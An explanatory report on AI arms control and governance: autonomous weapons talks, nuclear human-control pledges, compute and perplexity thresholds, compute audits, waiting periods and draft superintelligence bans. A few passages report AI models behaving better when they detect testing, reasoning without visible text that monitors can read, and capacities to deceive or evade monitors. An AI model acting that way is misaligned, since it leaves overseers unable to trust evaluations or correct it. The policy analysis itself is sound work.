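The events of 2026 come close to testing this. If states had held back because they didn't know what a treaty would cover, agreeing on a definition should have made at least some opponents more willing to negotiate. The US delegate praised the new definition as flexible and clear, and said it had long eluded the group. Russia welcomed the report that contained it. But in November both countries still opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The dispute on the last night was about whether to negotiate and whether to mention prohibitions,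 not about what an autonomous weapon is.

The test is imperfect because the September definition bound nobody. In den Bosch called it a "working characterization", and the text allows later changes. Governments may have accepted it for that reason. Sari expects the unresolved questions to return in any future negotiation. A state that had to give up weapons would care a great deal about whether the definition covered a sensor network or a missile-defence gun.

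Still, more than 70 governments were ready to negotiate from the same imperfect text that Russia and the United States considered insufficient. The most likely explanation is that the two countries want to stay free to develop these weapons, and that arguments over wording helped them do so. Their positions on wording also fit this interest, since a state that wants the weapons benefits from a narrow definition, or from a broad one with weak duties attached.

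Supporters could write a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties ban the weapons outright, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against moving the subject out of the convention, because it includes states with very different military capabilities. A separate treaty could have stricter rules, but would probably not bind the countries whose weapons worry its supporters most.

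### The US-China statement on nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define AI, human control or the decision.

The two presidents could do without definitions partly because the commitment concerned a single decision that each government already reserved for its top leaders. Neither president had an obvious reason to hand that power to a computer. Autonomous drones, by contrast, are useful to armies now, so a government that accepted a vague rule about them might have to give something up once others began to interpret it. The statement was also not legally binding, and neither country had to dismantle or disclose anything.

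The two governments left open how far AI may influence the decision. A president learns of an attack through satellites, radars and staff. AI could interpret the signals, estimate what the enemy intends and recommend a response. During the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that no missiles were coming. An officer who saw only a high-confidence summary from a computer might have found it harder to reach that judgment.

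The difficulty is partly statistical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real attack happens on one day in a million. Software detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is

(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.00001) ≈ 0.09

About ten in every eleven alarms would be false. A president who knew only that the software caught 99 per cent of attacks might think an alarm was almost certainly right, and might have only minutes to decide. A human would still make the final choice, which would satisfy the wording of the 2024 statement.

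The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022 to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" could extend the promise beyond the launch decision to early warning and advice. The three governments did not say which actions were critical, a question that does not arise under the narrower 2024 wording.

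The statement also doesn't specify which human must be in control, or when. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system, known in the West as Dead Hand, to order a retaliatory launch if an attack had killed the country's political leaders. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to take the last step. That might count as human control even though the political leaders would be dead.

Nobody can verify the commitment from outside. A missile looks the same whether a president or a computer orders its launch. Inspectors would need to see the command system, which both countries guard closely because an enemy who understood it might be able to disable it. Even full access would show only the software installed that day, not whether a leader would question its advice. The two governments accepted a promise they couldn't check, presumably because neither expected to gain much by breaking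 it.

### Confidence-building and the NPT conference

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. Two years later, the US delegation at the CCW suggested that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law of war to autonomous weapons, and called this a confidence-building measure. India similarly wanted states to use the expert group to compare their national practices. Such exchanges could show whether two armies mean the same thing by "human judgment", though each would choose what to reveal.

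Rules of behaviour might be easier to check. In 2021 the American researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. A captain doesn't need to know what software steers an uncrewed ship to see whether it keeps well clear. Such an agreement would not limit the weapons, but it could reduce the risk that one country mistakes a malfunction for an attack. It would do nothing about AI inside a nuclear command system, where other countries can't observe its behaviour.

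The US and Chinese governments have not turned their shared interest into anything so specific. The AI guardrails that Trump endorsed after meeting Xi in November 2026 remain undefined.

The NPT review conference of May 2026 might have extended the 2024 promise to more states, but its drafters cut the references to human control. They also cut many other disputed passages, so the deletion does not prove that a nuclear power had abandoned the principle. It left the 2024 statement as a promise between two of the five recognized nuclear powers, with no equivalent agreed by all the NPT's parties.

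## Ways to measure and limit AI development

Under laws in the European Union, California and New York that regulate the most capable AI models, a developer's duties depend partly on how many arithmetic operations went into training a model. Diplomats who wanted a rule on human control of weapons had no such quantity to count. By the end of 2026, some leading models fell below the American threshold, and researchers at the biggest AI companies were arguing in public about what to measure instead.

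### Why lawmakers count training operations

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It learns by predicting text, which software first cuts into short pieces called tokens. The total number of arithmetic operations used in training is the model's **training compute**. A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer can calculate this before training starts, and so know whether a law with a compute threshold will apply. Large training runs also need thousands of expensive chips, which are hard to hide. For years, models trained with more compute were usually more capable. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies. Computing power therefore looked like a rough counterpart to plutonium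 and enriched uranium.

The training compute thresholds do not mark a point where danger begins. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to report on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, which was more than any known model had used. The EU chose a figure ten times lower for its AI Act of 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but California adopted its 10²⁶ figure later that year in a law known as SB 53.

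| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Legal effect | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" | The model counts as a "frontier model" |
| Main duties | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks |
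| Ways to adjust | The Commission can change the figure or add a smaller model to the list | The legislature must change the law; a state department will advise it every year from 2027 |

The thresholds in both laws only determine who must test, report and publish. Neither law forbids training a larger model. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶, and the American thresholds were still in force in December 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

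### How the number drifts

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, explains that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this software efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The estimate is uncertain, so the table below also shows a slower rate.

| Time since a capability took 10²⁶ operations | Operations needed if efficiency triples each year | Operations needed if efficiency improves sixfold each year |
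|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

At the sixfold rate, a new model could fall below even the EU's threshold within two years and still be as capable as an earlier one that exceeded California's. To keep covering the same capability, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold by about 14 per cent every month.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) showed that the drift already matters. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually guessed higher. Kaplan also thinks a company might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶, though it would still need a great deal of computing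 for experiments and for generating training data.

His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute can miss capable models, and that it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). At the sixfold rate, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress, so lawmakers would soon have to cut the threshold again.

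McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. An efficient developer can stay below the threshold with an excellent model, even when a wasteful developer exceeds it with a mediocre one.

The word "most" in the disclosure allows for exceptions, and Anthropic would still be a frontier developer under SB 53 if just one of its models had passed 10²⁶. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have done so. The anonymous poster who started the discussion had called the news very bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities need. If they first appear in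 models well above 10²⁶, monitors can still look for large training runs, though each gain in efficiency makes those runs smaller.

### Later training and reasoning at the time of use

Developers train a modern model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving problems, writing working code or behaving as its developer wants. The EU and California both count operations in the later stages toward their thresholds, so a developer can't avoid a threshold by moving work out of pretraining. But an operation in one stage may add much more capability than an operation in another, so two models trained with the same total number of operations can differ widely in capability.

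A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which passes on some of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. It is debatable how much of the large model's training should count towards the small one's total.

Computing that takes place after training doesn't count at all, although it can improve the results considerably. Many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so for the model with 200 billion parameters:

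- An answer of 500 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations.
- An answer after 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 4 × 10¹⁶, or 200 times as many.

A model may solve a problem when it reasons for longer that it gets wrong when it answers briefly. A user can also run many copies of the model and keep the best result. Neither method changes the model's training compute, which stays at 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, so a regulator who knows only that figure has an incomplete picture of what the model can do.

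### When a proxy stops serving its purpose

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), calls this kind of failure **governance misspecification**, which occurs when a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on a proxy. The rule may cover too little, too much or both. A speed limit is an imperfect proxy for safe driving, since some people drive safely above it and others drive dangerously below it, but it is much easier to follow and enforce than an order to "drive safely". A regulator therefore has to decide whether a proxy is close enough to its purpose to be worth the errors.

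One of the article's historical cases is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bars its parties from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union was then developing a missile that would enter an orbital path but come down on its target before completing a full circuit. Only a full circuit counts as an orbit, so the missile complied with the treaty. It could still attack from space and avoid the main US warning radars. The United States extended its warning systems in response, and in 1979 the two governments agreed to ban such missiles in SALT II, which never entered into force.

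The treaty's wording, "in orbit", left a gap from the day it was signed. A compute threshold, by contrast, can serve its purpose well at first and later stop doing so, even if no one looks for a loophole.

LawAI recommends using fewer proxies, reviewing rules often and updating them quickly, and stating a rule's purpose in its text. A statement of purpose would help a court interpret an unclear word such as "orbit", but it would do little for an exact number, because 9 × 10²⁵ is below 10²⁶ regardless of the law's purpose. Frequent updates address drift better. Updating is easiest for a body like the European Commission, which can change its threshold without a new Act, and much harder under a treaty like the ABM Treaty, which required both parties' consent for every change.

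Using fewer proxies would mean regulating capability itself, which requires tests that people trust. As a compromise, OpenAI suggested in November 2026 using a number that reflects what a model has learned rather than how much computing its developer used.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

By then many people in Washington and the AI industry favoured **pacing**, or controlling how fast AI develops instead of stopping it. Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* on 18 November that nobody knew what pacing meant or how it would work.

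Four days later came an answer from OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by **pretraining loss**, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. To calculate it, a developer shows the model text that it did not see in training and records the probability *p* the model gave to each token that actually came next:

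loss = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Perplexity is another way to express the loss, and a lower value is better. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity equals *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one in four, the loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

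Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Perplexity suits this purpose because it sums up broad ability in a single number and can keep falling after models score so close to 100 per cent on ordinary tests that those tests are no longer useful. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test, and a developer can measure it before the reinforcement learning stage begins.

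He also published loss figures for OpenAI's own models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then began to fall seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. At the old rate, developers would take more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below the current best model's loss, but at the new rate they would take about four months.

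OpenAI tested the models on a fixed set of internal code, which it acknowledges is small. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden acceleration may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. He also warns that scores depend on the test data and on how each model splits text into tokens, so one company's figures can't be compared directly with another's. A common test set, kept by a neutral body, would partly solve this problem.

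*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki himself named four weaknesses. Besides the problem of comparing companies, loss ignores progress outside pretraining, nobody knows how low it can go, and it has no clear connection to tests that would tell a developer what to do. The last weakness matters most for a safety rule. Inspectors use 8 kg of plutonium as a benchmark because physicists know roughly how much a bomb needs, but no one can yet name the loss at which a model becomes able to do something dangerous. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

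### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan welcomed the figures and published Anthropic's in return. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

His strongest evidence is about reinforcement learning, which loss does not capture. Anthropic scores models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The table shows some of the scores from Kaplan's charts, as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (机器之心 and Faisal, 2026). The two companies' losses are on different scales, so they can be compared only within each company.

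| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's strongest internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

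A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates roughly the least it can do, not the most.

His clearest examples date from 2024 and early 2025, when developers were first working out how to use reinforcement learning on a large scale. In 2026 loss fell quickly again and scores rose, so a limit today would probably slow the leading companies. But METR found that the capability index had sped up far less than the fall in loss. The relation between the two is too unstable for anyone to convert a loss limit into a capability limit.

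Kaplan also objects that a loss limit would be easy to evade. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a developer could let its loss get worse without losing business, and might do so through ordinary technical choices without meaning to cheat. By contrast, a company that wanted a low score on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. Larsen and colleagues agree that developers could game the loss measure. They think competent auditors would catch crude attempts but might struggle to say what counts as gaming when a company changes its training method for its own reasons.

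The remaining drawback is that a limit on pretraining might make models less safe. Developers would have a reason to start from smaller pretrained models and push reinforcement learning harder. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, and if one of these rewards the wrong behaviour, heavy training can strengthen that behaviour. Kaplan reports that the larger of four recent Claude models misbehaved less in automated tests:

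- Haiku 5.5: 3.19
- Sonnet 5.5: 3.10
- Opus 5.5: 2.79
- Fable 5.2: 2.67

Lower scores are better. The support is weak, as Kaplan acknowledges. Fable 5.2 had the best score but was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better.

Some evidence also supports OpenAI's position. Developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, and OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing any. A more capable pretrained model may therefore be harder to supervise. Kaplan replies that the AI systems used for monitoring can improve too. Nobody has enough data to say which effect is larger, so it is unclear whether the models developers build under a loss limit would be safer.

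Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures: a capability score after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside each company would check these on unreleased models, which Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept. His scheme covers more of the danger than a loss limit, but it has more numbers to dispute and would need a rule for combining them.

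Larsen and colleagues, who work with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down, still think a loss limit would be better than nothing because it would establish a standard that people can improve later. Their main worry is that researchers would keep finding better training methods that went unused while the limit was in force. If a company then broke the limit, or someone stole the methods, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without the limit. They would therefore prefer to restrict research on training methods as well. In his article, Pachocki does not say who would decide whether a company had kept to the limit.

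The two companies agree that AI should not improve itself without human oversight, and each disclosed commercial secrets to advance the discussion. By contrast, the Soviet and American delegations of 1958 would not tell each other where their missiles were. The companies' shared aim has made a technical argument possible, but they have not yet agreed on a limit.

### Limiting the computing spent on better models

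Another approach is to limit how companies use their chips, regardless of what models result. A company uses its chips to serve customers, run safety checks, test ideas and train new models. If it could use only a small share of them to improve capabilities, progress should slow even if it kept them all.

Limiting work that improves AI capabilities requires deciding which work does so. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three tests for a definition. First, cutting the work it covers should slow AI progress substantially. Second, this should remain true when companies relabel or rearrange their work to avoid the limit. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

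The simplest definition that passes all three would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield reject it because they want companies to be able to use the remaining computing for safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information. They therefore exempt "narrow" safety work and "narrow" product development. Safety work must be narrow to qualify, since research that teaches a model to follow instructions reliably can make it both safer and more useful. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than exempt capabilities work by mistake. They ignore activities that use little computing, and they would drop the exemptions if officials found them too hard to apply.

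A strict limit would also restrict safety research that happens to make models more capable, and some of that research may be valuable. The Acheson-Lilienthal board could sort nuclear activities by what they made physically possible. AI research is harder to sort this way because an experiment's effect on capabilities may be unclear until it has finished.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to check a limit on how much computing a company uses for capabilities work. The company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran and what data it used. Software and staff would sort the jobs, and work that helped both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities work. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify them. In their example, a company that now uses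 about two thirds of its computing for capabilities would cut that share to a fifth and serve many more customers.

The public report would also describe some of the projects that the company had classed as harmless, for example 30 chosen at random in proportion to the computing they used. If 10 per cent of this computing really went to capabilities work, the chance that at least one such project appeared among the 30 would be

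1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

If only 2 per cent did, the chance would be about 45 per cent. Readers would also have to recognize the project from the company's own description.

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown. They think further measures could keep auditors' error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried hard to mislead them. In a blog version of the proposal, they suggest limiting capabilities work to 15 per cent of computing from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year. If the 6 per cent refers to a company's total computing, a company that reported using 15 per cent for capabilities work might really be using 21 per cent, 40 per cent more than the limit.

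The error would also be large in absolute terms. Suppose a company had the equivalent of a million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Six per cent of them would be 60,000 chips:

10²⁶ ÷ (60,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 4.2 million seconds, or about 48 days

The computing power left uncertain in the accounts would be enough to train a model at California's threshold in seven weeks. Safeguards inspectors at the Rokkasho plant faced a similar problem with plutonium, and used cameras and seals to supplement the accounts. AI auditors would also need evidence beyond the accounts, such as interviews with staff and access to the company's records.

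Audits could be useful well before they became that precise. If a company cut its capabilities work from 66 to 20 per cent of its computing, the change would far exceed the margin of error, and its competitors could believe it. Dean and Larsen would first include the disclosures in the safety plans that SB 53 requires, and later attach legal liability to them, as with financial statements. They warn that executives might lie, that staff might deceive their own managers, and that companies might skew their classifications without outright deception.

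### Waiting periods

A limit can also take the form of a waiting period. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a company should have to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. He suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. The wait is meant to slow **recursive self-improvement**, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait and delay the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

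In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) put these measures into a forecasting model. The figures are medians from very wide ranges, so they are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

| Measure | Estimated delay to full automation of AI research | Estimated delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
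| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By contrast, in Lifland's model the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The company continues its other research during the delay, so it can use better methods when it starts the training run.

The number of days is as exact as any limit in a nuclear treaty, and an evaluator inside the company could check it against the logs. Deciding when the wait should start is harder. Amodei's rule would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so someone has to decide how much greater is significant, and several small improvements might add up to a large one without triggering the wait. Lifland's estimate for the longer period generously assumes that the wait applies to every improvement, however small.

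Amodei also wants governments to be able to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk, even one that a company uses only internally. Lifland supports this but expects officials and companies to dispute the decisions, because the science of assessing such risks is still too weak to settle them. He and his colleagues prefer to slow development mainly by capping the computing power used for AI research.

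## Draft treaties on superintelligence, and whether exact rules must come first

The AI companies' pacing proposals would slow the development of more capable models. Some researchers and legislators want governments to forbid superintelligence altogether, and a few have drafted a treaty or law to do so. They had to describe a system that nobody has built and decide who could change the description once people know more.

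### Limits on computing

An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with a limit on computing power as its main rule. It borrowed principles from the NPT and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention.

Other proposals set different limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that Bilge would let only an international laboratory develop models above 10²³ training operations. Miotti and Wasil would let only a multinational consortium develop models above 10²⁴. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would reserve models above a "tolerable" level of risk for an international laboratory but set no numerical threshold, so somebody would have to judge the risk of each model.

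The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, has written a much more detailed text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It defines superintelligence as an AI so capable that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test a model against that definition, so the draft also sets technical limits and treats anyone who exceeds them without permission as trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would not have to prove what a model might have become. The 1946 board would similarly have treated any private uranium mine as a breach.

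| Activity | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10²² operations | Allowed without oversight |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | The developer's government must report it in advance; an international agency may monitor, refuse or pause it |
| Training run above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Owning chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s | Allowed only in declared facilities that the agency monitors |
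| Research on better training methods or AI chips | Monitored or banned, as the agency decides |

MIRI's November 2025 version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has the same training limits. It notes that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the proposed maximum. California's law, by comparison, requires reports only starting at 10²⁶ operations.

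The limits on chips and on training fit together. An H100 can perform up to 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16 of them would reach the banned level in

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years

In practice they would take longer, because chips rarely run at full speed. Someone with a legal, unmonitored set of chips would therefore need years to train a banned model. The same chips could perform more than 10²² operations in a week or two, so a developer could easily hide a run that the treaty required its government to report.

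Better software would make all these limits too loose, as it has with existing compute thresholds. To prevent this, MIRI's draft would restrict the research that produces better software. The agency would interview scientists who used to work on banned subjects, and keep track of their jobs and whereabouts. Few arms control agreements have gone that far, but without a measure like this, the training limits would become looser each year.

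The draft would also let the agency's director-general tighten a limit immediately if delay would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a 15-member council approved it. The council would have 24 hours to seek consensus and would then decide by majority. Ten members would make a quorum, so six votes could change a limit for every country in the treaty. The United States, China and the other permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto.

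Under the ABM Treaty, either government could block a revision indefinitely. MIRI's procedure suits a fast-moving technology much better, but it requires powerful states to accept limits they might have voted against. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto under the Baruch Plan, and the United States and China seem unlikely to be more willing to give up theirs over AI.

The draft's enforcement clause makes the exact limits matter even more. As a last resort, a party with "credible evidence" of a violation could sabotage or bomb AI facilities in another country, including one that never joined. A mistaken estimate of training compute could start a war, whereas under California's law it would lead to a missing report. MIRI acknowledges that its numbers are guesses and need further study. It also thinks a real treaty might leave such details out, as the NPT left inspection procedures to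 later agreements between each country and the IAEA.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

The main American proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, starts from what an AI system can do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and presented the bill on 23 September.

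The definition changed in those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar that preceded the full text, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The version described in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) requires a system to exceed human ability. A model exactly as good as a human expert at most things would have been illegal under the first wording but not necessarily under the second. Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

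The bill goes further by banning systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which means any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the capacity to:

- automate AI research or greatly accelerate it
- get round restrictions in order to hack into computers
- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

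Nobody would be allowed to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits. The traits are more directly related to the danger than a count of training operations is, and better software would not make them outdated. But a developer can calculate training compute in advance, while it may discover a trait only by testing a finished model. By then it would already possess the model illegally. Some of the traits are also very broad. For example, a model that can write a convincing lie on request arguably has the capacity to deceive.

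The ban on superintelligence would be permanent unless Congress lifted it. A separate pause on other advanced AI would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, with advice from a scientific board. Companies would then submit their plans before developing these systems and need approval before deploying them. The department could presumably update its rules faster than Congress could pass a new law, but the government would have to create the department first. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

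Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an opinion piece by Del Schlangen, objects that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. The sponsors' press release stated that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, and both abilities are on the bill's list. METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mainly because the company used AI in its research. Schlangen allows that people could argue about what "greatly" accelerating research means, but the word "automate" has no such qualification. He adds that a developer could commit a crime through recklessness, without intending to break the law.

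Casar came closest to replying when he said, in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), that the bill would not pause all AI systems. This does not answer the objection, which concerns only the most capable models. The sponsors could reply more directly that they want to cover today's leading models because those models are already dangerous. But they would then be proposing to withdraw products that many people use, a much bigger step than banning a future invention.

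By contrast, MIRI's draft limits further training but does not ban the many existing models that anyone can download, because MIRI considers it impossible to stop people using them. By November, Casar was also talking about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, and he thought some Republicans might support it. According to Reason, the September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

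The bill is unlikely to pass Congress. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a similar one in Britain's Parliament, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that these very rarely become law.

### The case for exact rules first

The legal argument for settling exact rules first starts with timing. If a law bans "AI that causes human extinction", nobody can establish a breach until it is too late to act. Laws on other dangerous activities can apply before any harm occurs. European data protection law lets regulators fine a company for weak security even if no data has leaked. Export-control law can punish a company for supplying restricted software without a licence, whatever it intended.

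Ordinary law can tolerate vague terms because society survives when a court misjudges whether a killing was murder or manslaughter. Supporters of exact rules think a superintelligence ban leaves no room for such mistakes. They expect companies to treat it like tax law, where lawyers find arrangements that obey the text but defeat most of its purpose. If the only penalty is a fine, a company may count it as a business expense. If AI safety specialists don't define the forbidden precursors, legislators will probably choose whatever is easiest to measure, such as training compute.

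The argument about timing is correct for a law that forbids only the final harm. It doesn't apply to the two main drafts, because both also forbid something that comes earlier. A regulator can also act in advance without an exact threshold if the law requires developers to prove safety before they proceed. The NRC can refuse a licence for a new type of reactor because the applicant hasn't shown that it is safe enough, even if nobody has agreed on a temperature limit for it.

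The nuclear precedents are weaker than supporters suggest. They cite three figures as bright lines: zero yield for tests, 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg over 300 km. None of these is a treaty ban stated as a number:

- The test-ban treaty forbids nuclear explosions without defining one, and the phrase "zero yield" does not appear in it.
- The kilogram figures are goals for inspectors, not limits on how much a country may own.
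- The missile figures come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement that exporting countries set up in 1987. It discourages sales of such missiles but doesn't stop a country from building its own.

New START's limit of 1,550 warheads and the ABM Treaty's limit of 100 interceptors per site would have been better examples. Both were real limits, and each government could check whether the other complied. They applied to weapons that both governments already had or knew how to build. For future technology, the ABM Treaty relied on a procedure instead.

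The Chemical Weapons Convention shows another way to combine a broad ban with exact lists. It forbids any toxic chemical, even one not yet invented, unless the owner has it for a permitted purpose and in an amount that fits that purpose. Separate lists of named chemicals determine what companies must declare and which sites inspectors may visit. Novichok nerve agents were not on the lists when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, but using them as weapons was already illegal. An AI treaty could similarly ban superintelligence in general terms and use compute thresholds to decide whom to inspect. The comparison is imperfect because chemists can usually tell whether a substance is poisonous, while AI researchers can't yet tell which model will lead to superintelligence.

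Exact rules can also be easier to evade. The 1994 US assault weapons ban named particular models and listed features such as bayonet mounts, and manufacturers soon sold similar rifles without the listed features. A company that doesn't know exactly where officials will draw the line has more reason to stay well away from it. But vaguer rules have this effect only if companies trust and fear the officials who enforce them, and no international AI agency exists yet.

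### The case for starting with a goal

The opposing argument is that governments with a clear, shared goal can work out the rules during negotiations, including which chips to track, how to measure dangerous capabilities and whether existing models should remain legal. Trade negotiators also start with an agreement in principle. Each government arrives with industries to protect, and learns only during the talks what the other will give up. By this reasoning, it is premature to say that China or the United States would never accept a treaty, because nobody has found out what either would want in return.

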